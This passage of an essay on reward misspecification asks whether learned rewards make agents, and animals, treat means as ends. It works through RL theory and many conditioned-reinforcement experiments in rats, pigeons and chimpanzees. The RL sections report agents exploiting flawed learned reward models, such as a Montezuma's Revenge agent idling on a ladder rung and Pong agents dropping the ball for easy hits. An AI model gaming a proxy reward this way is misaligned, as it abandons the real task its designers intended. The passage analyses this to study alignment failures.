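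The same values would be harmless as potentials. If the designer set Φ equal to V* and left γ at 1, the agent would receive a bonus of 18.6 for entering the instrumental state, 1.2 for moving to the terminal state, and −19.8 for returning to the common state, which add up to 0. Staying in the instrumental state would bring no bonus, so the averages would still be 0.19 for moving on and −1 for staying. Klassen points out that the optimal value function would be an excellent potential, since it makes learning easy. The problem in the three-state world comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state instead of only for the change in value.

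An environment is sensitive to this error when it has two kinds of states. The first kind, like the terminal state, offers a high reward but is hard to visit often. The second kind, like the instrumental state, has a high value and is easy to visit often, but earns much less than the average reward. The paper's hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the proxy reward function rewards each short success, the AI therapist might keep asking for short successes forever, because curing the patient brings a large reward only once, after which the patient leaves.

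The maze game has the second property only weakly, because an agent rewarded for keys could pick up each key only once and would eventually turn to the chests. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state world. Marklund et al. think that real reward functions will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value, so their definition of conflation is probably too strict to apply outside such examples.

### Learning a reward function from people's choices

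Designers often have the machine learn a reward function instead of writing one themselves. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A network then learns to assign rewards to states so that the clips the person picks tend to have higher totals. The method assumes that the person prefers clip A to clip B with probability σ(R̂(A) − R̂(B)), where R̂ is a clip's total learned reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns this difference into a probability.

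But people also care about what will happen after the clip ends. A chess player may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, even though the player cares only about winning. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) therefore models a person's score for a clip as the rewards along the way plus the person's estimate of the final state's value.

Suppose a person who chooses in this way compares two one-step clips that start in the same state, one ending in state a and the other in state b. The reward for the starting state is the same in both, so it cancels. The person picks the first clip with probability σ(V(a) − V(b)), but the learning method models this probability as σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)). With unlimited data, the method can match the choices only if r̂(a) − r̂(b) equals V(a) − V(b). If the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward equals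 the value everywhere, up to a constant. This is Theorem 2 of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and it amounts to conflation with β = 1.

Theorem 3 applies the result to the three-state world, for a person whose values are correct. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, the learned reward function gives about 18.6 per step for staying in the instrumental state and 0.38 for moving on. The agent stays there for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. So a person can understand the world perfectly, choose sensibly every time and still produce a reward function that leads to the worst possible policy. With longer clips, the learned reward blends reward and value. Marklund and his co-authors expect the agent to fail in that case too, but Theorem 3 covers only the one-step case.

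Marklund and Van Roy propose to learn two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for value. The choices contain enough information to separate the two functions because a clip's score includes the reward of every state it passes through, but the value of only the last one. They tested the method on simulated choices in a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. This person therefore attached a high value to the other corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices.

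Even in this tiny world, the method needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Learning was slower when the simulated person's values were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the final values then cancelled. If a mixture of 6 per cent is enough to trap an agent, a method that only approximately separates reward from value may not be safe.

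### The agent at the top of the ladder

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without giving them the score. The agents learned from an expert player's demonstrations and from a reward model, a network trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the hidden game score.

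In one test, the researchers froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key that is needed to finish the level. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Finishing the level is rewarded only once, but the agent can collect the reward for the top rung any number of times, so the game has both properties that make an environment sensitive.

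The case is a good example of an agent getting stuck because a means was rewarded, but people's foresight may not have caused it. The frozen models appear to have come from runs in which the program made the comparisons, using only the points scored within each clip. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the agent may instead have exploited rewards that the model had placed at slightly the wrong time, since their models matched the true score less well over short intervals than over long ones. A model trained only on which clip was better can easily assign reward to the moments just before the points arrive.

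The runs with human judges offer better evidence that people reward means. The researchers had told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but the judges preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could then make an easy hit when play restarted.

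In all these cases the reward function was wrong. The agent on the ladder earned plenty of the reward it was trained on, whereas the maze agent, which had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward function, lost reward by collecting surplus keys. A researcher can therefore tell the two failures apart by calculating how much training reward the strange behaviour earns.

The two failures need different repairs. More training in mazes with surplus keys might fix the maze agent, but more training on the same reward model would strengthen the ladder agent's habit of staying put. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When judges kept making comparisons during training, they could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it became common, which corrected the reward function.

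The top rung was a primary reward for this agent from the start of training, so the agent never went from wanting it as a means to wanting it as an end. The rung was only a means in the game, but the reward model made it an end for the agent by rewarding it.

### Why a reward for means can help

An agent that can already find the best policy for the true reward gains nothing from being rewarded for means as well. But most agents have short lives, poor memories or mistaken beliefs, and Singh and colleagues found that such agents can earn more true reward if they are also rewarded for something else. They call the true reward fitness, by analogy with evolution, and search for the reward function that leads a given learning agent to the highest fitness.

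In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in a grid of nine squares, laid out as three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird's fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

The bird planned its moves using a model of the world that it learned from experience. The model was seriously flawed because it took no account of where the bird had been recently. After the bird had eaten a worm in some corridor, the model went on predicting worms there, even if the bird had just looked and found nothing. The researchers compared a reward given only for eating with combinations of that reward and a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same square.

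| What the bird was rewarded for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and neglected actions (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward function gave much more weight to exploring than to eating, although exploring was worth nothing in itself. It still included some reward for eating, because otherwise the bird would have eaten worms only by accident.

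This bonus avoided the trap of the three-state world because it gave no reward for immediately repeating an action. It equalled 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square, so it was 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. The bird could keep collecting the bonus only by moving around the grid, which was also how it found worms.

In a second experiment, an agent in a grid of 36 squares could eat only by opening a box and taking the food on the next step, before it escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. When food was available throughout the agent's life, the best function gave 0.7 for having just eaten with both boxes open, and 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box while hungry. In another version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, and the best function still favoured opening boxes. The agent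 "played" with the boxes meanwhile and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. But some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often instead of eating what was inside.

Potential-based shaping could not have produced these gains. It leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does little for a bird whose flawed model leads it to the wrong policy. It is also equivalent to a set of starting values, so its influence fades with learning. Singh and colleagues note that a shaping bonus for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted through 10,000 steps without food. A lasting reward for a means can keep a limited agent using it through a long period when it doesn't achieve the end.

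These results are compatible with the three-state example. Singh and colleagues tested each reward function by the fitness of an agent that learned from it and kept the one that worked best, whereas a person who picks between clips makes no such test. The three-state example also assumes an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly, while the bird and the box-opener were too limited to find the best policy for the true reward. If a designer makes an agent more capable but leaves its reward function unchanged, the agent will need less help from that function and may become better at exploiting it.

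Rigoli offers a similar explanation for why animals and people might acquire new rewards during their lives. Working out every consequence of a choice is often impossible. Chess has far too many possible continuations to work through, and Rigoli supposes that hunting was no simpler for our ancestors. Money leads to good things in most situations, so a person can save a lot of thought by seeking money without considering the details of each one. Computer scientists use the same idea when they split a long task into subgoals and have the program plan only as far as the next one.

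Rigoli presents this as a possibility. Saving computation explains why an animal wouldn't calculate every consequence, but not why it would keep wanting a subgoal after learning that it leads to nothing else it wants. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs a number for the state where it stops looking, but that number can be a cached prediction of later reward. Someone who stored a forecast of what money brings would save as much thought as someone who wanted money for its own sake, but would lose interest once money stopped buying anything.

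## Animal experiments that stop the primary reward

Experimenters can test whether an agent keeps wanting a means after it stops working more easily in animals than in people, because they can control what an animal learns about a cue and then cut the cue's link to food. B. F. Skinner used this method in 1938. According to a 1961 abstract quoted on the website Behaviorist Book Club, he used a stimulus that had accompanied reward to alter the course of extinction. If animals whose presses still produce the stimulus keep pressing longer than animals whose presses produce nothing, the stimulus has acquired some of the food's reinforcing effect.

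Many later experiments on conditioned reinforcers made the food rare without stopping it. A light that precedes food one time in four is still a means to food, so an animal that works for the light may be acting sensibly. These experiments measure how strongly a cue can motivate an animal. The experimenter has to stop the food completely to find out whether the animal would still want the cue if it no longer led to food.

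### When food still follows the cue sometimes

Under a second-order schedule, an animal works for a brief cue and must earn several cues for each reward. In *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, Leonard, Elam and colleagues (2025) trained mice to press a lever for sucrose solution. The number of presses required varied between 1, 3, 10 and 30, with an average of 11. At first, every completed run of presses earned sucrose with a tone and a light. Later, sucrose came with only every second run, then every third, and finally every fourth, while the other runs earned just one second of tone and light.

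By the end, each drop required an average of 44 presses. The mice pressed more than they had when every run earned sucrose, although they were getting less of it. The cue may have kept them pressing, but a mouse that needs four times as many presses for each drop has a reason to press more even without the cue.

A better test keeps the work required for sucrose the same and breaks the link between pressing and the cue. Leonard and colleagues did this by presenting the cue at irregular times, about as often as before, regardless of what the mouse was doing. They cite earlier experiments in which this change, or removing the cue, consistently reduced responding. In their own mice, nicotine had increased pressing among the slower mice when presses produced the cue, and breaking the link abolished this effect. Nicotine also had no such effect when every run earned sucrose, so it seems to have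 strengthened the cue's effect on the mice rather than their motivation in general.

Second-order schedules can sustain very long stretches of work. Behaviorist Book Club quotes the abstract of an experiment in which squirrel monkeys operated a key for food or cocaine. The reward came only at the end of every tenth five-minute interval, so a monkey worked for at least 50 minutes to get it. A two-second stimulus marked the monkey's progress, so even a monkey that cared only about the food or cocaine would have had good reason to keep working.

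A chained schedule divides the work into links, each with its own signal. A pigeon might peck a red key until it turns green, then peck the green key until food arrives. The change to green could itself reward pecking the red key, or the bird might peck red only because doing so leads to food. Bell and colleagues (2013), whose experiment Behaviorist Book Club summarises, therefore held the total time to food constant in a two-link chain. A stimulus that reliably predicted food still increased pecking across the whole chain.

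In 1997 Williams used a chain of three links to test whether the middle signals reinforce behavior because they are close to food or because they lead to the next signal. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, a distinct signal for each link produced stronger conditioned reinforcers than closeness to food alone. Temporal-difference learning gives one reason to expect this, since it passes value back from each signal to the one before. But the chains still ended in food, so the experiment did not test whether the birds would peck for the signals without it.

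Token experiments have the same limitation. *Token Reinforcement*, a blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, traces the research to Wolfe (1936) and Cowles (1937), in which chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre earned coin-like tokens that they could exchange for food. Penn State lecture slides describe the tokens as poker chips that could also be exchanged for social interaction. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite both experiments as evidence that chimpanzees connect a token with the value of the food they can get for it, and respond to token and food in similar ways.

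*Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting* describes a modern version of the procedure. In each session, keepers put out 150 tokens, 25 for each chimpanzee. The chimpanzees could push a token through the mesh to a nearby researcher for a piece of carrot, or carry it to a more distant one for a grape. Because every token could be exchanged for food, the design can show whether the chimpanzees will go farther for a grape, but not whether they would keep collecting tokens if neither researcher was there to take them.

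### When the reward never comes back

The new-response test stops the reward completely. *Effects of dose on acquisition and persistence of a new response* (Robertson and Jutkiewicz, 2020) used this test with 48 rats and remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. Over five days, each rat received 100 infusions of the drug and 100 presentations of a cue, which was about two seconds of white noise and light. For half the rats, the cue came with the drug. For the others, separate timers controlled the cue and the drug, so the cue did not predict when the drug would come. The chamber contained nothing to press or poke, so the rats could not form a habit of doing either.

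The researchers then stopped the drug and added two holes to the wall. Poking one hole produced the noise and light about half the time, and poking the other did nothing. The rats had an hour a day with the holes for 28 days. The table gives the average number of pokes per rat over the 28 days.

| How the noise and light came in training | Pokes in the hole that produced them | Pokes in the other hole |
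|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 321 | 110 |
| On a separate timer | 222 | 99 |

Even the control rats preferred the hole that produced the noise and light by more than two to one. Rats may find such events mildly rewarding in themselves, or the two timers may have coincided often enough for the rats to learn a connection. Without a control group, an experimenter would have attributed the whole preference to the drug. The pairing added about 98 pokes over 28 hours, or three to four an hour. Rats also differed widely, and some of those trained with the drug hardly worked for the cue.

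The effect lasted longer at higher doses. At the lowest dose, the paired and control rats never differed much. At the middle dose, the difference in their preference for the active hole was still medium or large, by the usual conventions, up to day 20, and at the highest dose up to day 28. However, each group had only eight rats, and chance alone often produces a medium-sized difference in groups that small. No comparison of active poking on a single day reached statistical significance. The researchers ended the test after 28 sessions because the paired and control rats no longer differed in how often they poked the active hole.

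A slow learner could have learned the cue's value as quickly as these rats did and still held an outdated forecast four weeks later. The rats trained with the drug produced the cue more than 160 times on average without receiving any drug. A learner that corrects a tenth of its error each time would have lost nearly all of the cue's value after 50, but nobody knows the rats' learning rate. A learner that corrects only a hundredth of its error would have reached 63 per cent of the cue's full value after 100 pairings, and would have kept a fifth of that after producing the cue 160 times without the drug.

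Robertson and Jutkiewicz also review earlier work on the persistence of drug cues. Di Ciano and colleagues found that rats tested every day kept working for such cues for 14 days in one experiment and 16 in another. Di Ciano and Everitt (2004) found that the cues kept their effect for up to 59 days when the tests were intermittent. None of these experiments continued until the rats' responding had fallen to the level of controls, so the effect might have lasted longer. But a rat tested only occasionally has fewer chances to learn that the drug has stopped, so the number of times the cue has appeared without the drug is a fairer measure of persistence than the number of days.

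### Drug cues and food cues

Rats seem to work harder for a cue paired with cocaine than for one paired with food, even when they prefer the food. *Conditioned stimuli associated with cocaine* describes an experiment in which rats could choose between cocaine and grain, each with its own sound and light. They chose grain on about 70 to 80 per cent of trials. The researchers then stopped both rewards until the rats gave up pressing, and afterwards let presses produce the cues again. The rats now pressed more for the cocaine cue than for the grain cue, and still did so three and eight weeks later. If they had wanted each cue only for the reward it led to, they should have pressed more for the grain cue.

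A second experiment replaced cocaine with sucrose. The rats chose sucrose over grain about as often as the earlier rats had chosen grain over cocaine, and this time the cue for the preferred reward produced more pressing. The mismatch between reward and cue in the first experiment therefore doesn't come from the procedure.

This might mean that cocaine gives cues a value that is partly independent of the drug's own. But the rats made their choices while both rewards were available, and they may have wanted cocaine more after weeks without it. They were also pressing levers that had once delivered the rewards, so old habits could have contributed. The new-response test would have excluded that possibility.

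*Is sweetened water solution more reinforcing than cocaine* reports the opposite ranking in rats that worked for both cocaine and saccharin-sweetened water for six months. The rats gave themselves almost 1,300 doses of cocaine on average, over a period long enough for the drug to change their brains. When neither reward was available, they pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever. Long exposure to a drug therefore does not guarantee that an animal will seek it more persistently than something sweet.

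How fast a drug arrives also seems to matter little. *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* compared 5-second injections with 90-second ones. Rats from both groups learned a new response for the cues alone and performed it equally vigorously, although injection speed had a small effect on how long they persisted.

### Why irregular rewards slow the loss

After a reward stops, animals often take longer to stop responding to its cue if the reward had followed the cue only some of the time. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* describes this effect in fear learning, where the outcome is unpleasant, such as a shock. Fear of the cue extinguishes faster if the shock always followed it during training than if the shock followed only sometimes.

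The simple temporal-difference update predicts the reverse. If food worth 1 always follows one light and follows another light one time in four, the lights' values settle around 1 and 0.25. When the food stops, both values shrink by the same proportion on each trial, so the second light should always have a quarter of the value of the first.

The result makes more sense if the animal is also judging whether the world has changed. If food has followed every light, the first light without food is strong evidence of a change. If food has followed only one light in four, ten lights in a row without food would occur about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰) even if nothing had changed, so the animal needs a longer run of failures to be equally sure.

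On this account, the animal persists because it has good reason to expect that a reward may still follow the cue. This affects how to interpret second-order schedules, in which most cues arrive without a reward. If Leonard and colleagues had stopped the sucrose for good, their mice might have kept working for the tone and light for a long time only because three in four cues had come without sucrose all along.

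### What comes back after extinction

Under the simple update, extinction erases what was learned. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, makes the same assumption. The paper adds that researchers now widely agree this assumption is wrong, because an extinguished response can return without new training.

An extinguished response can return as time passes, which researchers call spontaneous recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Quirk, who extinguished rats' fear of a cue and tested different groups after delays of up to 14 days. The rats stayed in their home cages during the delay and never encountered the cue, but the groups tested later showed more fear.

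Responses to food cues also recover after extinction. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* describes an experiment by Brooks and Bouton in which rats' responses to a tone that no longer predicted food recovered over six days. The responses recovered less if the rats saw a visual cue that had been present during extinction, which suggests that the rats had learned something during extinction and needed a reminder of it.

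A single encounter with the reward can also revive a response, an effect called reinstatement. In *On the role of A2A and D2 receptors*, rats had pressed a lever 1,300 to 1,400 times a session for sweetened milk. After ten days of extinction, either some milk or the cue that had accompanied it made them press again.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response after a change of surroundings. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* tested it in groups of 11 rats. The rats learned in one chamber that a cue predicted sucrose, and began visiting the sucrose port when the cue appeared. The researchers then extinguished this response in a second chamber. Renewal was clearest when the rats returned to the first chamber, where they again visited the port in response to the cue. Port visits in a third chamber did not differ significantly from those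 in either of the other two, so that result was unclear. Rats that learned and extinguished the response in the same chamber showed no renewal when they moved to a new one.

A model of stored values can reproduce the separate extinction memory that Fernando and colleagues describe if it treats the light in chamber A and the light in chamber B as different states. Extinction in chamber B then reduces only the value of the light in B to 0, and the light in A still has its value when the rat returns there. But *Translational neuroscience measures* also mentions recent data suggesting that extinction sometimes erases the old memory.

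Nearly all of this evidence concerns what animals expect or fear when a cue appears. Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether the same is true of conditioned reinforcers, so we do not know whether a rat that has stopped working for a tone would start again after a few weeks or in another chamber. The experiments with milk and cocaine come close to testing this. In the cocaine experiments, however, the rats' pressing was extinguished while the cues were absent, so the rats had not learned that the cues no longer led to anything. A direct test would let rats work for the tone until they gave up, then offer it again after a delay or in another chamber.

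Even a clear recovery would not show that the rats wanted the tone for its own sake, because an expectation such as "in this chamber, the tone means food" could recover in the same way.

### Reinforcer or signpost?

Some psychologists doubt that cues like these reward behaviour. A rat may work for a tone only because the tone signals that food is near, just as a walker follows signs to an inn without valuing the signs, and would stop following them if they pointed somewhere else. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, considers this "means-to-an-end" account a plausible alternative to the idea that cues strengthen the behaviour that produces them.

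Shahan's argument depends partly on resistance to change, which is how well a response holds up when disrupted, for example by feeding the animal beforehand. Many researchers use this to measure how strongly past reward has established a response. Shahan reports that varying the conditioned reinforcement does not appear to affect resistance to change. If cues strengthened behaviour as food is supposed to, better cues should have made the behaviour harder to disrupt.

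Shahan also takes seriously the idea that food itself works as a signal. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* discusses an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which pigeons that had just received food in one place had to go to another to get more, and learned to do so. This is evidence against the view that food simply strengthens the last response, because the pigeons should then have stayed and repeated it. It doesn't rule out subtler versions of reinforcement, because switching also earned food, which could have strengthened the whole sequence of eating and then moving.

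Williams (1994), in *Conditioned Reinforcement*, defends the older view and argues that research had by then answered the critics. Some of the evidence comes from Williams's work with Dunn. A 2014 book chapter, also titled *Conditioned Reinforcement*, reports that they found conditioned reinforcers could substitute for primary ones when animals learned to tell two stimuli apart. The chapter also reports that animals learn more slowly without the conditioned reinforcer.

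However, a cue can also speed up learning without the animal valuing it. Any striking event just after a response may make the response easier to remember when food comes later, and a cue that lasts until the food arrives may help the animal connect the response with the food. To exclude these effects, an experimenter has to compare the cue with an equally noticeable one that never preceded food, as the new-response test can do.

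Some results from that test don't fit well with a pure signpost account. For example, Sharpe and colleagues found that rats would not work for a sound that made them look for food.

Differences between individual animals suggest the same thing. When a lever slides into the chamber just before food, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever, while goal-trackers go to where the food will appear. Both have evidently learned that the lever predicts food. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports a test of more than 1,500 rats that could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly. Both kinds learned to do this, but sign-trackers poked more and earned more appearances. They also pressed the lever more each time it appeared, so part of its attraction may have been the chance to handle it. Still, knowing what the cue predicts does not seem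 to determine how much a rat will work for it.

Animals will even work for a signal that cannot help them get food. In an observing-response task, the animal cannot affect whether food comes, but it can respond to learn in advance whether it will. Suppose the chance of food is 0.5. A signal that food is coming raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, and a signal that it is not coming lowers the prediction to 0. The prediction errors are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0, so an accurate temporal-difference learner has no reason to prefer seeing the signal.

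*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* gives two explanations for why animals learn the response anyway. Information may be rewarding in itself, which would make it a primary reward like the curiosity that Singh and colleagues describe. Or the good-news signal may have become a conditioned reinforcer because it was paired with food. By the same reasoning, though, the bad-news signal should repel the animal. The second explanation therefore works only if good news attracts the animal more than bad news repels it, and in that case the animal values the signal more than it would if that value accurately forecast the food to come.

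Even if an animal values a signal more than the signal's prediction of food would justify, that value may still depend entirely on the animal wanting food. Stopping the food cannot show whether it does, because the animal still wants food throughout the test. To find out, the experimenter has to change how much the animal values the food.

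## Animal experiments that make the primary reward worthless

In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested whether rats would still work for a food's cue after being put off the food itself. As Rigoli describes the experiment, the rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea and puts rats off whatever they have just eaten. Finally, the rats got a lever that turned on the cue but never brought sugar, and they learned to press it.

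The test rules out both old habit and the expectation of sugar as explanations, so the result is the best evidence from animals that a means can become valuable independently of its original end.

### How well the result holds up

In 2007, Burke, Franz and colleagues repeated the test in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*. Eleven hungry rats learned that a 30-second cue came before three flavoured sucrose pellets. Some then ate the pellets in their home cages and were immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After two or three sessions, they refused the pellets. The others received the same pellets and injections on different days, so they had no reason to associate the pellets with the illness.

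The researchers then removed the food cup and let the rats make two new responses, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One response produced the food cue for one second about half the time, and the other produced a control cue equally often. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and spoiling the pellets made no detectable difference (p > 0.62). Twelve more rats, the healthy controls in a study of brain damage, gave the same result.

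Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, used three seconds of darkness as the cue. They spoiled the food for some of 27 rats and then tested all of them for half an hour. The rats strongly preferred the lever that turned off the lights, and those with spoiled food did not press significantly less than the others (p = 0.11). The rats had already pressed a lever for food in a different chamber, but that habit would not have made them prefer one of two new levers. Twelve other rats that had experienced the darkness without food showed no significant preference for it, so darkness was probably not attractive in itself.

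Both experiments found no effect of devaluation, but their samples were too small to rule one out. An experiment with 27 rats in two groups will usually detect a difference only if it is larger than about one standard deviation. With 11 rats, the difference must be nearly twice as large. The cue evidently keeps some of its attraction after the food is devalued, but it could lose a good part of that attraction without these experiments detecting the loss.

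Another possible weakness is that the rats became ill in their home cages, so they might still have valued the pellets in the test chamber. This is unlikely, because Burke's group later found a cue that rats stopped working for once the food was devalued.

### A cue that is only a means

Most food cues probably both bring a particular food to mind and arouse a general feeling that something good is coming. Burke and colleagues designed a cue to bring the particular food to mind without arousing the general feeling.

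The experiment used two flavours of pellet that rats liked equally. Light A came before one flavour and light B before the other. The researchers then played a new sound, X, together with light A, and another new sound, Y, together with light B. Both combinations now led to the flavour that had followed light A. The rats therefore had nothing new to learn from X. Y came with a change of flavour, but the new flavour was no better than the one they expected.

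The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts what the rats should learn about the value of Y. In this model, cues that appear together make a joint prediction, and the animal learns from the difference between that prediction and the reward. If both flavours are worth 1 and light B already has a value of 1, the error is

1 − [V(B) + V(Y)] = 1 − (1 + 0) = 0

so Y gains no cached value. A rat that also keeps track of which food follows which cue can still learn that Y leads to A's flavour. If it works for Y, it should do so because it has that food in mind.

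The five rats in this test worked more for Y than for X (p = 0.006), and about as much for Y as for light A, which had been trained in the usual way. In a follow-up experiment in the same paper, Burke and colleagues found that healthy rats stopped pressing for Y entirely once the food was spoiled, so they valued Y only as a means to the food. These rats evidently knew in the test chamber that the food was spoiled, so ignorance is a poor explanation of why other rats kept working for ordinary cues.

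Spoiling the food did not measurably reduce pressing for A, and the rats did not press measurably less for Y than for A. This is puzzling if an ordinary cue such as A attracts a rat both by recalling a food and by having a value of its own, because spoiling the food should remove the first attraction, and Y had only one of the two. Perhaps either attraction alone is enough to produce the usual amount of pressing, or perhaps the groups were too small to show the differences.

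### Does cached value enter the reward function?

Rigoli explains why the ordinary cue keeps its value. The cue first gains a cached value as the animal learns that food follows it. Later, when the animal decides what to do, this cached value enters its reward function, and the animal treats the cue as an outcome worth having.

Rigoli cites the follow-up experiment by Burke's group as support for this. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, did not work for Y but worked normally for an ordinary cue. Rigoli concludes that the region helps an animal seek a cue as a means but is not involved in representing acquired rewards.

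Other lesion studies show a less clear division. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that damage to this region stopped rats from adjusting their responses to a cue when the food it predicted lost value, although they still adjusted actions that had earned food. This fits Rigoli's view. But damage to the posterior part also disrupted sign-tracking, in which animals approach the cue itself, and many researchers take this behavior as evidence that the cue has gained motivational value.

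The basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, seems to be necessary for both kinds of attraction. Burke and colleagues found that rats with damage there learned normally that a cue predicted food but would not work for the cue, whether or not the food was spoiled. The damage also reached the neighbouring central nucleus in some rats, which may have contributed to the result.

Rigoli's first step has good evidence behind it, since cached value explains why animals keep pressing after the food is spoiled. The evidence for the second step is weaker. Rigoli infers it from the rats' choice of the cue, but an actor–critic agent would make the same choice without any change to its reward function.

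A longer test might help distinguish a stale forecast from an acquired reward. The healthy rats' preference for the food cue in Burke and colleagues' experiment grew over three days, but a stale forecast could also have produced this growth. In the earlier example, the lever would keep gaining value for about a hundred presses at a learning rate of 0.01.

Longer tests have their own problem, because after many days a rat may press a lever out of habit. Gerdjikov and colleagues suspected that this happened in their main experiment, in which they did not spoil the food. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, made rats press more for the cue on the first day but had no significant effect on the next three. The rats preferred the cue lever on all four days. The researchers suggest that the rats initially pressed expecting food and that a more automatic process took over as this expectation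 faded.

A further experiment tested whether amphetamine worked by strengthening thoughts of food. If it did, the drug should have had less effect after the food was devalued. Devaluation did not significantly reduce the effect, so the experiment did not support this explanation.

A more direct test of Rigoli's second step would devalue the cue as well as the food. After a rat had learned to press a lever for a light, the experimenter could take the lever away and pair the light with a mild shock. When the lever returned, a rat that had been pressing to get the light should avoid the lever at once, whereas a rat that had been pressing out of habit should continue until it saw the now unpleasant light again. Stopping at once would show that the rat had treated the light as an outcome when it planned its actions, as Rigoli's account requires.

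Even this test would not rule out that a rat keeps pressing because it expects the light to lead to something good, without any idea of what. Burke and colleagues describe the value that survives devaluation as "general affect", a good feeling not tied to any particular food. Nausea after eating one kind of pellet would not correct that expectation, so the rat might still value the light as a means to some reward. A cached value is much the same, since it stores how much reward to expect but not which reward.

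### Cues two steps from the food

A cue's distance from food also affects how much an animal's response to it depends on the food's value. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light predicts food, and then hears a tone before the light, with no food afterwards. The animal begins to respond to the tone as well. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Rescorla then devalued the food. The animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, even though they had learned to respond to the tone only through its pairing with the light.

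*Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) reviews further evidence that responses to a second-order cue, one paired with a cue for the outcome rather than with the outcome itself, can survive the outcome's devaluation. Holland and Rescorla found in 1975 that devaluing food left these responses intact. Rescorla had earlier obtained a similar result with a loud noise, after getting the animals used to it. The responses usually also survive if the experimenter presents the first-order cue alone until the animal stops responding to it.

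Cached value can explain this. The tone gains value from the light while the light is still valuable, and later changes to the food or the light do not affect the tone's stored value unless the tone is presented again. The light, however, came directly before food, so it also reminds the animal of the food and loses its effect when the animal no longer wants the food.

The tone might instead have become linked to the animal's reaction to the light. Rats jerk their heads at sounds that predict food and rear up at lights, and Holland used this difference to test the idea. When a sound came before a light in second-order conditioning, the rats mostly jerked their heads at the sound, so they had not simply transferred their response from the light to the sound. Gostolupce and colleagues conclude that the sound becomes linked to the motivational state that the reward produces.

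They also cite an experiment with hungry and thirsty rats, in which second-order cues became linked to the specific motivation that the reward served. A second-order tone may therefore lose its attraction when the animal does not need any food. The tone could still be an acquired reward, because food is also rewarding only to an animal that needs it. But this is another reason to doubt that spoiling a single food shows a cue's value to be independent of everything the cue was once a means to.

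Rigoli goes further and concludes that the animals treat the tone as an end and no longer as a means. There are two reasons not to accept this yet. First, the experiments measured responses that the tone triggered, and as Rigoli acknowledges, nobody has shown that an animal will work for a second-order cue after its food has lost value. Second, the animal's response to the tone tends to weaken as it hears the tone before the light more often.

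The earlier calculation for the lever and the light predicts this decline, because a tone that comes before an unrewarded light is in the same position as the lever. Gostolupce and colleagues describe a rat study in which a hundred pairings turned a second-order cue into a signal that the expected outcome would not come.

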